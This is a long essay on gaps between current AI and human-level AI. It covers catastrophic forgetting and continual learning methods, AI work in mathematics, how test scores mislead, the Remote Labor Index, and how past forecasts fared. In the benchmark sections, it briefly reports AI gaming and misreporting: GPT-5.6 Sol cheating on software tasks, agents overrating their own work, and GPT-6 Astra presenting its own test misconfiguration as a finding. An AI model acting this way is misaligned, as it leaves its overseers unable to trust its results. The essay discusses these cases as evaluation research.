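A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, and adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Now it has to learn to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new example alone raises *a* to 3 but doesn't change *b*, because *b* has no effect when the second input is 0. The network now gets the new answer right, but its answer to the old question is 4. Training on both examples together would find *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, which make both answers right.

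Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the problem could be. As French (1999) explains in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a network on 17 sums that involved adding 1 until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums that involved adding 2. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, the network got only 20 percent of the old ones right. It got 1 percent right after ten rounds and none after 15. People forget much more gradually. Volunteers in an earlier experiment learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then lost those pairs little by little as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

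A network that seems to have forgotten everything can often relearn it quickly, so some of the knowledge may still be there. French also described experiments in which networks stopped forgetting catastrophically once they had trained on a random sample from a very regular subject. Language models can still forget, even after training on an enormous variety of text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters whose knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all got worse as developers trained them on further tasks, with the larger models losing more.

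### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known remedy comes from DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, slowed down learning on the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, was published in a journal in 2017. It trains the network to minimise this quantity:

L = L_new + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

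- L_new is the network's error on the new task.
- θ_i is the current value of weight number *i*, and θ_old,i is its value at the end of the old task.
- F_i estimates how strongly the network's answers on the old task depend on that weight.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

The sum runs over all the weights. Each term works like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer. If λ is 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the total when F_i is 10, but only 0.0125 when F_i is 0.1. Training therefore mostly changes weights that are unimportant for the old task. The researchers expected this to work because a large network can usually solve a task with many settings of its weights, so one that solves the new task is likely to be close to the old setting.

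They tested the method on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. Ordinary training made the network forget earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all the weights equally protected the old task better but left too little freedom to learn the new one. With elastic weight consolidation, the network remembered the old task and learned the new one. They also had a network learn ten Atari games, returning to each from time to time. They counted human-level play as 1 point per game, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training, the total never rose above 1. With the new method, the network learned several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

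The formula is limited because it treats each weight separately. In the two-weight example, *a* and *b* are equally important to the old answer. If the old and new tasks count equally, the method raises *a* to 2 and leaves *b* at 1, which makes both answers wrong. It misses the solution *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 because it penalises both changes, although they cancel out on the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found that the method rated some weights as irrelevant even though disturbing them lowered the network's score.

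van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, found a more serious limit. They taught networks the ten digits in five pairs, starting with 0 and 1. Then they tested the networks either with a hint about which pair a digit came from or with no hint. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Training method | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 19.9 |
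| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6 | 20.0 |
| Practice on generated images of old digits | 99.5 | 90.8 |
| All digits together | 99.7 | 97.9 |

Without the hint about which lesson a digit came from, elastic weight consolidation was no better than no protection against forgetting. It scored about 20 percent, as would a network that recognises only the last two digits it learned. The methods that worked without the hint mixed in reminders of old material, a technique called replay. The test without the hint is closer to what human-level AI would need, because a person who learns about zebras doesn't need to be told whether the next animal comes from the zebra lesson or the horse lesson.

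### What developers use instead

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before they release it, so a user who tells the model it made a mistake doesn't change the weights. Developers have several ways to make up for this.

The simplest approach is a long prompt. It keeps the exact words of everything that fits, and the model can use them immediately. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the newsletter Transformer. But models use some parts of a long prompt better than others, and they have no access to whatever doesn't fit. The company also has to pay for the model to reread the same material in every session.

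Retrieval keeps the material in a database outside the model. A program searches the database for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The database can hold far more than a prompt, and people can correct or delete what is in it. But a passage is useful only if the search finds it, which is hard when nobody knows it is relevant. Retrieval also works better for facts, such as a customer's address, than for skills, such as an experienced salesperson's sense of when to stop talking, because skills are much harder to store in a database.

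A model can also write notes for itself, which keep the main lessons in a short form that people can check. Some agents also write down working procedures. Voyager, an agent from 2023, saved pieces of code that had worked and combined them in later tasks, so learning a new skill did not damage an old one. Notes leave out whatever their writer thought unimportant. Hou and colleagues warn that an agent may undo a hard-won improvement after summarising its work, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

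Periodic retraining is the only one of these substitutes that changes the weights, so it can give a model a new skill that it no longer has to look up. But retraining is slow and expensive, and most of what happens in a particular office or conversation never gets into the training data. Transformer reports that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. A reader objected that they can continue training from the existing weights and mix in some old data. Research cited by Hou and colleagues supports the objection, since models with up to 10 billion parameters absorbed new text this way with almost no loss. Low-rank adaptation is a cheaper option that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. It works for modest changes but not for turning a model into an expert on something very different.

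Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples written by others. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own answers, which strengthens good answers it already gives some of the time. Examples written by others may require the model to change much more, even if it already had another way to do the task.

### Models that update themselves

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to have a model learn from a text as a student might, by writing notes and studying them. The model read a passage, wrote down some things that followed from it, and trained on what it had written. It then had to answer questions without seeing the passage. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. These are the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters, in percent:

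| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's notes after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training the small model on the passage alone hardly helped. After it learned to write better notes, it did slightly better when trained on its own notes than on those of the much larger GPT-4.1. It still got more than half the questions wrong, even though the researchers had chosen passages that it could easily understand when they were in the prompt. As it was trained on one passage after another, its scores on earlier ones gradually fell. The method is also slow to train, because judging a single set of notes requires training and testing a model, which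 takes 30 to 45 seconds.

Google researchers have tried changing the network's design. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a whole model as a set of nested learning processes. Its test model, HOPE, has several memories that update at different speeds, so the fast ones can take in new information at once while the slow ones retain what the model already knows. This resembles a common account of the brain, in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly.

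HOPE did better than standard transformers on several tests, but its versions had only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still had to prepare the training data. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of *Nested Learning*, also doubted that it was enough. *VisionHOPE* (2026) reports that when HOPE's self-modifying part was adapted to images, its updates became unstable unless the size of each step was controlled.

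*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting in language models to the weights used to score possible next tokens, specifically those for tokens that rarely appear in the new data, such as many English words when a model trains only on Korean text. A small change to the training procedure prevented 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven tests, without making the models worse at learning the new material. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5 percent. The result is encouraging because the change is simple, but a model that forgets half as much with each update will still lose a lot over many updates.

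Some narrow systems that keep learning are already useful. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with other methods. In June 2026, MVTec added a continual learning feature to its industrial image recognition software (*Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, Automation World, 2026). Both systems do much the same kind of task as products or conditions change, which is easier than learning a new profession.

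Most of what companies sell as continual learning for general-purpose agents consists of notes and revised instructions. An article in the newsletter Gradient Flow, *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, counted more than 20 startups working on continual learning and predicted that regular weight updates would come later, first for high-volume work with clear feedback.

Forgetting is only part of the reason companies keep a released model's weights frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that its safety reviews and test results apply to the old weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar point in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. A model that learns from its users could also pick up bad habits from them or reveal their private information. Companies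 might therefore keep weights frozen even if they knew how to prevent forgetting, so the lack of products that learn after release doesn't by itself prove that nobody can build them.

### Does human-level AI need continual learning?

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years, though he has since become more optimistic about AI progress. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle. The argument compares models to employees. Someone who has done a job for a year is usually much better at it than an equally clever newcomer, thanks to many small corrections that nobody wrote down. A model with frozen weights is in some ways still a newcomer after a year of use, because such corrections don't change its weights.

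Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a similar view in a January 2026 interview (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He said that putting a user's data in the prompt was not enough and that ideally the model itself would change over time, a technique that "has not been cracked yet". He thought human-level AI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, and continual learning was one of his candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much more optimistic at the same Davos meeting, expecting AI to produce Nobel-level research in several fields within two years (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

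Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Others doubt that a model's weights need to change at all. The researcher Nathan Lambert expected further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. On this view, a large enough prompt, good retrieval and careful notes could do the same job as learning in the weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a weaker claim, that language models could transform the world even without continual learning. That may well be true, but they could do so without reaching human level.

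The ARC-AGI-3 games offer some evidence for both sides. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, but only when software preserved its reasoning. It did worse with just its own notes, which suggests that the notes left out things it needed. Preserving all the reasoning is practical for a short game but not for a career. GPT-5.5 needed about 13,000 tokens per problem at its highest setting, so a prompt of 2 million tokens would hold its work on about 150 problems before something had to decide what to keep.

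The verdict on continual learning is "open". The substitutes are good enough for many jobs, and nobody has shown that human-level AI must store what it learns in its weights. But no general-purpose model has been shown to improve through months of experience as a person does, either by updating its weights or by using the substitutes.

### Building on earlier knowledge

Cumulative learning has come much further. Russell wrote in 2022 that prior knowledge is essential for generalising from a few examples. Language models use prior knowledge in this way whenever they learn a new term from a definition in the prompt. The self-adapting model also used prior knowledge to work out the implications of a passage, and it learned more from these than from the passage alone.

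Mathematics is a harder test because its concepts depend heavily on earlier ones. Some recent AI work extends human methods quite directly. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* described AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves with unusually rich sets of rational solutions. The searches broke the record using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

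OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 is better evidence that AI can add something new. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly outperforming the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of famously difficult problems. Even stating this requires concepts that people developed over decades. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof to contain a completely new construction.

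Human mathematicians can reuse a good construction in other proofs, and a system that learned cumulatively would do the same with its own. Work on multiplying large matrices shows an early sign of this. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a faster method in October and an AI-generated proof in November that no method can do fundamentally better. The second result completes the first, but both concern the same question and came from the same company within weeks. They are weaker evidence of cumulative learning than a later system using an AI's idea to open up a different subject would be. The Unique Games construction was only two months old in December 2026, so it is too early to expect many uses of it.

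A later model can learn such a construction from its prompt or its training data, as a student learns a theorem from a textbook. AI can therefore build on its own discoveries from one version to the next without continual learning. But working on one problem for a year also changes how a mathematician approaches the next, and a model with frozen weights gets that benefit only as far as its notes preserve it.

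In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. They were criticizing how AI companies use famous problems, not questioning whether machines can learn. But the distinction matters here because understanding why a theorem is true, rather than just knowing that it is, helps later researchers prove other things. In January, Hassabis drew a related distinction between solving a conjecture and coming up with an important new one or a new theory of physics. He thought AI was nowhere near doing the latter. A new construction inside a proof is a step in that direction, though it is not a new theory.

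The verdict on cumulative learning is "tests passed, ability disputed". Models clearly use human concepts to learn new material and prove new theorems, which is most of what Russell asked for. It is less clear how well they can develop their own concepts and use them to learn things they otherwise could not.

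## When a passed test shows that a gap has closed

Language, causal reasoning, cumulative learning and knowing which facts matter all received the verdict "tests passed, ability disputed". The disagreement is largely about how much a test score can show about a machine.

Brooks thought people often misread such scores. An exam designed for people works because a person who passes it does so in a human way, and therefore has some general competence in the subject. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether a candidate would recognise a pedestrian carrying a ladder, because anyone who can see well enough to drive would. A program may get the same marks in a different way, so its marks are much weaker evidence of what else it can do. Brooks was thinking of reports that AI had done well on a Japanese college entrance exam or an American school science test. He added that even for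 people, marks are a less reliable sign of general competence when teachers teach to the test.

The same assumption can make a machine look less capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could carry only its own notes from one move to the next. People don't lose their train of thought after every move, so those who design exams for them don't have to account for this.

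### How scores can mislead

In 2017, the best program on SQuAD, a test with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, scored 84.7 percent, while people scored 91.2. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph mentioned that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. A program answered correctly at first, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added that a quarterback of that name had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

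The average score of sixteen programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5 percent, mostly because the researchers tried up to five sentences per question and counted the worst answer, which gave people more chances to make a mistake. When the researchers added one sentence, chosen at random, people scored 89.2 percent and the programs averaged about 47. The programs had trouble telling a sentence that answered the question from one that only shared words with it.

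Irrelevant text can still mislead 2026 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got the car wash question wrong when the question came with a long commercial prompt, though such a prompt is a much bigger distraction than a sentence about a football shirt.

Some questions contain cues that let a program find the answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. On the causal reasoning test CLadder, a simple classifier got most of the answers right this way, and language models in 2026 probably use such cues too. Researchers can also use a simple classifier to find better questions. Where it does no better than chance, as on CLadder's counterfactuals with fixed rules, a language model's high score is much better evidence of reasoning.

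A model may also have seen the test during training, which researchers call contamination. This may partly explain why language models reproduced well-known causal graphs much better than a newly published one. Contamination was still a problem in late 2025, when Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without being given it. The obvious remedy is to use new questions, and some models still score highly on them, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the 2026 linguistics olympiad.

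Small changes of wording used to affect models' results a great deal, for instance on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations. They now affect the best models much less, at least on easy questions. When Google DeepMind gave these models four variants of each problem in November 2026, they made few mistakes, and most of those could have been random, so the wording may not have made much difference.

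Models can also cheat. According to *AISN #76*, a 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested under the same conditions. Sometimes the test itself is poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its latest reviews of AI benchmarks, Epoch AI rated one as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others.

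### Changing the standard

The opposite complaint is that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. If they do, no result can count against them. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, observed that many prominent claims about what people can do and AI can't had quickly proved false, and that it now seemed difficult to create a lasting benchmark. Tests still don't last long. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty.

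However, some critics had objected before any machine passed. Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that programs would beat the Winograd schemas without understanding them, and Brooks rejected tests of performance in 2018. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) also argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI benchmarks lean heavily towards abilities that AI has already mastered. They define "cognitive dark matter" as brain functions that affect what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their examples include metacognition, lifelong learning and social reasoning, all related to items on the older lists. If they are right, a critic who asks for a new test may be asking about something the old tests never covered.

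Critics have a good reason to replace a test if they can show that a program without the ability being tested can pass it, as the classifier did with much of CLadder. A language model's passing the test is not enough reason by itself.

Agreeing in advance on the test, its variations and the passing score would be fairer to both sides. Suppose a critic doubts that models can tell which facts are relevant. The critic and a developer could agree on 200 new questions, each in four versions, one with an irrelevant paragraph added. They could also agree that the gap has closed if a model scores within 3 points of a group of adults on every version. This would prevent the critic from asking for a fifth version later and the developer from reporting only the best of the four scores. If someone found a flaw in the questions, the two sides would have to fix it and keep the same threshold.

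The organisers of the ARC competitions set a threshold of 85 percent for their grand prize, but they have also released harder puzzles as models improved. Brooks's standard, the opinion of informed people after long use, has no such threshold.

### Paid work

Brooks had imagined two systems, a carer for an elderly person and a hospital planner. He did not want competitions for them and was content to let the market choose the best versions. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is close to this idea because it tests whether AI can do work that people have paid for.

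*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. An AI agent gets the brief and the files needed for each project. Three people then decide by majority whether its work meets the brief as well as the professional's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed marking schemes, but an agent's work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

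In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six of them. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' work and missing parts in 35.7 percent. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one view to the next.

The later scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page comparing the company's newest model with others.

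| Published | Model or agent | Projects completed at a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A better setup probably accounts for part of the rise. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours for each project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a second agent criticised each draft the way a demanding client would. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 is therefore too small to show which is better, but Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead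 of both.

The index avoids several problems with ordinary tests. Only ten projects are public, so contamination is unlikely, and the evaluators look at the finished work instead of a short answer. But the researchers chose projects whose briefs contained everything the freelancer needed to know, though finding out what the client wants is often a large part of the job. They also left out work that requires dealing with clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Because each project stands alone, the index can't measure whether an agent would improve after a year with the same client.

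People would probably not score 100 percent either, because a second competent freelancer would not always match the first. The work also becomes harder to judge as it improves, and Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as agents produced more complex work. In 2025 the evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, about as often as two evaluators would if each rejected 97 percent of projects at random (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94).

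One result from the index illustrates Brooks's point about competence. In METR's software tasks, work that takes people longer is harder for AI, but on the index, the models' success rates did not fall as the human working time rose. The models needed only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, tasks that a skilled professional can do quickly. An employer can usually assume that a person who can do a difficult job can also do easier ones in the same field, but this assumption is much less safe with AI.

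### Work that is hard to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its abilities do.

Epoch AI found the same contrast when it tested models on its own work. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked it to design a new one. Its graphic was cluttered with information, while a human designer's was simple. The models did better at coding and data analysis.

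Training methods may help explain this. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and open-ended work is hard to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human evaluators on older models, but it passed far too many projects from newer ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8 percent and the humans passed 8.33 percent.

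In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice the mismatch, which AI agents still do poorly. Using an AI judge to give rewards would therefore risk training models to produce attractive fakes.

However, it is unclear whether the chasm is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in a little over a year, and much of that work is open-ended. The overall score does not show whether the improvement came mainly from projects that are easier to check, such as interactive charts. There is also no common scale for comparing progress on proofs with progress on design, so people can disagree about which is faster even when both are fast.

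### A checklist

Anyone who wants to know whether a passed test shows that a gap has closed can ask four questions:

- New items: does the model also succeed on questions that people wrote after its training ended, or have kept secret?
- Altered items: how far does its score fall when somebody rewords the questions or adds irrelevant material, and how far do people's scores fall on the same versions?
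- Long use: do people who rely on the model for this kind of work still have to correct it? Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.
- Failures: would a competent person make the same mistakes? In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careless junior researcher might do that too, but hardly any animator would deliver 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes. Such a mistake doesn't prove that the ability is missing, but it is a reason not to assume that the model has the other skills a person with the same score would have.

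## How the lists did as forecasts

Someone who lists an ability as a missing breakthrough claims that machines lack it, and usually that they will continue to lack it until somebody has a new idea. Machines lacked every ability in the table when the lists appeared, so the third column shows whether they still do in December 2026. The last column shows whether closing the gap took a new idea.

| Gap | Verdict | Do machines still lack it? | Did it take a new idea? |
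|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday facts | Closed mainly by scaling | No | No |
| Learning a new task from a few examples | Closed with a further idea added | No | Yes |
| Managing one's own thinking on checkable problems | Closed with a further idea added | No | Yes |
| Writing and debugging larger programs | Closed with a further idea added | No | Yes |
| Planning up to a week's work with familiar levels | Closed with a further idea added | No | Yes |
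| Understanding language | Tests passed, ability disputed | Disputed | Mostly no |
| Causal reasoning | Tests passed, ability disputed | Disputed | In part |
| Knowing which facts matter | Tests passed, ability disputed | Disputed | Unclear |
| Cumulative learning | Tests passed, ability disputed | Disputed | Unclear |
| Judging physics in pictures and video | Open | Yes | Not yet known |
| Discovering new levels for planning | Open | Yes | Not yet known |
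| Learning from as little data as a child | Open | Yes | Not yet known |
| Continual learning | Open | Yes | Not yet known |

The people who wrote the lists were good at spotting weaknesses. Five of the gaps have clearly closed. Four of those required a new idea, and scaling alone closed the other.

However, the lists suggested that each gap might need its own breakthrough, and these four closed mostly thanks to the same one, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, together with software that lets a model act, see the results and keep its notes. The authors were much better at identifying deep learning's weaknesses than at predicting what would fix them. Chollet expected program synthesis, Marcus wanted symbolic systems, and Russell mentioned probabilistic programming.

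### McCarthy and Russell

Most of the lists had no dates, but several of their authors gave dates elsewhere. In a 1977 newspaper interview, which Russell quotes, McCarthy said that human-level AI would arrive in five to 500 years. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

That range runs from 1982 to 2477, so the prediction could hardly fail. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 50 years, which is ten times 5 and a tenth of 500. Counted from 1977, that gives 2027, which looks surprisingly good. But McCarthy gave the same range again in 2004, and Russell wrote in 2022 that it was still true, which moves the midpoint to 2054 and then to 2072. The midpoint moved back a year for every year that passed, so the estimate can't reflect much of the progress made in between.

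Russell made a more specific prediction in February 2020, when he told the Carnegie Council that researchers had figured out vision in the 2010s and that the 2020s would be "the decade where we figure out language". He added that the result wouldn't be perfect. He was thinking of an assistant that could read someone's emails and know what to do if one of their children broke an arm at school. Most of this came true within a few years, so he was right about the timing, but he was largely wrong about the method. He had listed language among the problems that needed a conceptual breakthrough, and most of the progress came from scaling.

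In the same interview, he expected self-driving cars to become real products within five to ten years. This has also happened, at least for taxis, though people still help the cars remotely when they get stuck.

Russell's other forecast with a deadline has done worse. In 2022 he thought it likely that within a decade AI would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole path from input to output. He expected a return to systems built from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability. Deep learning would mainly connect these systems to raw data such as images. He expected this partly because people could improve such a system by giving it knowledge instead of more training data, and because deep learning's weaknesses might cause flagship projects to fail.

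The forecast runs to 2032, but no such swing has happened so far. Language models offer some of what Russell wanted from the alternative, since anyone can give them new knowledge in the prompt. The best case for his forecast is that models now often work with proof checkers, databases and ordinary programs, which do have clearly defined parts. In these combinations, however, the neural network usually does most of the reasoning.

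### Brooks's scorecards

In 2018, Brooks was "supremely confident" that it would take more than fifty years for an AI program to meet the requirements for an MIT degree. He reasoned that a program had beaten MIT students at calculus in 1961, yet 57 years later AI was still nowhere near a degree.

Nobody has put an AI through the whole degree, so the prediction hasn't formally failed. But AI now proves theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it could very likely pass most of the written exams in mathematics and computer science, though laboratory courses would be harder. Brooks had in effect extrapolated from the slow progress of the previous 57 years, but progress sped up over the next eight.

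Brooks doesn't grade this claim in his scorecards, which cover a separate set of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He published those predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thought many readers had found them very pessimistic in 2018.

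Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. He counts this as correct because language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the transformer paper had come out in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year. The grade is generous, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

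Brooks was stricter about another of his predictions, that by 2025 companies would be selling a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repetitive patterns. Language models avoid the repetitive patterns, but he marked the prediction as too optimistic because they remember only what is in their prompt. He thinks they will need a memory for events, and probably continual updating of the model. Brooks had underestimated the difficulty of long-term memory, which is still an open problem.

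Brooks's predictions about robots have done best. He predicted that no robot before 2028 would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and that none would be able to carry a parcel from a van to just inside a front door. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from August 2026, he declared both predictions correct 18 months early because nobody had reliably demonstrated either ability. Nineteen of his predictions across all three subjects are still open. The next one about AI is that no system before 2030 will have an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse.

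A forecaster can score well with "no earlier than" predictions just by choosing late dates. The ones about robots still deserve some credit, because companies were promising much faster progress. In 2019, for example, a carmaker and a robotics company made a film of a humanoid robot delivering a parcel.

Brooks says that research ideas, hype and the deployment of new technology move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by confusing them. That may explain his own record. After decades of building and selling robots, he judged well how long it takes to make a machine that is safe and useful in a home. The MIT claim was about what software would be able to do, and a single method improved software's results in many subjects at once.

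### Marcus's bets

In May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected human-level AI by 2029. The next day, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus named five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000. Musk would win if AI managed at least three, and Marcus later specified that a single system had to do them. Other people raised the stake to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), but Musk never replied.

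| What AI would not be able to do in 2029 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on | Doubtful: the best models still answer only about half the questions on one test with short videos |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably possible |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not possible: robots can tidy some unfamiliar kitchens, which is much easier |
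| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Partly possible: agents write much longer programs, but not reliably without bugs |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Nearly possible: agents have done it for some of the hardest proofs in mathematics, with people directing them |

Musk would therefore have a good chance of winning, with three years left. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus came to a similar conclusion, at one point giving a 96 percent chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

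Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted the bet in that title. In December 2024, he and Marcus agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. They left out cooking and other physical tasks, and added some very demanding ones. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91 percent (20,000 / 22,000).

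On the same Metaculus page, forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning the new bet, though they expected him to lose the earlier one. These forecasts are consistent because the new bet is much harder for AI. Three of its ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help. AI can fail only two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three, and if it completes only one, it must also complete the other seven. Marcus could therefore win even if most of the gaps on his 2018 list had closed.

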